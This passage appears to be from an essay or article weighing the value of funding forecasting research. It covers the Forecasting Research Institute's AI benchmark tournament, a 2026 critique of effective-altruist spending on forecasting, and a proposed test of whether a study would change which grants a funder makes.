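The closest public example involves questions that neither side found very informative. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters expected AI to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years. Progress on those tests also did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's effects. Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, says these findings contributed to Coefficient Giving's decision to invite proposals for better tests. Using two rankings to rule out questions in this way seems sensible, since the sceptical and concerned groups agreed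 most about which questions were least informative.

Rosenberg gave this example while defending forecasting research against *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a 2026 essay by a former top-ranked user of the prediction market Manifold. The essay estimates that the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money to where it does the most good, has put nearly $100 million into forecasting. It argues that donors can point to cage-free hens and lives saved from malaria, but not to important decisions that forecasts demonstrably improved. It concludes that if the early grants were bets on a large payoff, donors should stop making such bets. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* adds that many people in the movement enjoy reading forecasts, but its organisations struggle to use them in their grantmaking.

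Rosenberg replied that forecasts have informed AI companies and government agencies, but confidentiality prevents the institute from publishing most of the details. This may be true, but outsiders can't check it, and Rosenberg acknowledged a personal stake. Rosenberg also conceded that most forecasters seem to have substantially underestimated progress in AI's abilities. Similar errors could also distort the rankings, because a sceptic who gives a discovery a 1% chance could score the question far too low if the real chance is 20%.

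Another reply came from a researcher involved with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results. She thought that most organisations interested in forecasts would never do anything substantive with them. For those that might, she suggested measuring what share of their spending the forecasts inform and how much the forecasts change that spending.

A funder could apply a similar test before paying for a study of dangerous capabilities. It would list the grants it would make if evaluators found such capabilities, and the grants it would make if they didn't. If the two lists were the same, the study wouldn't help the funder choose between grants, even if every adviser had ranked it first.
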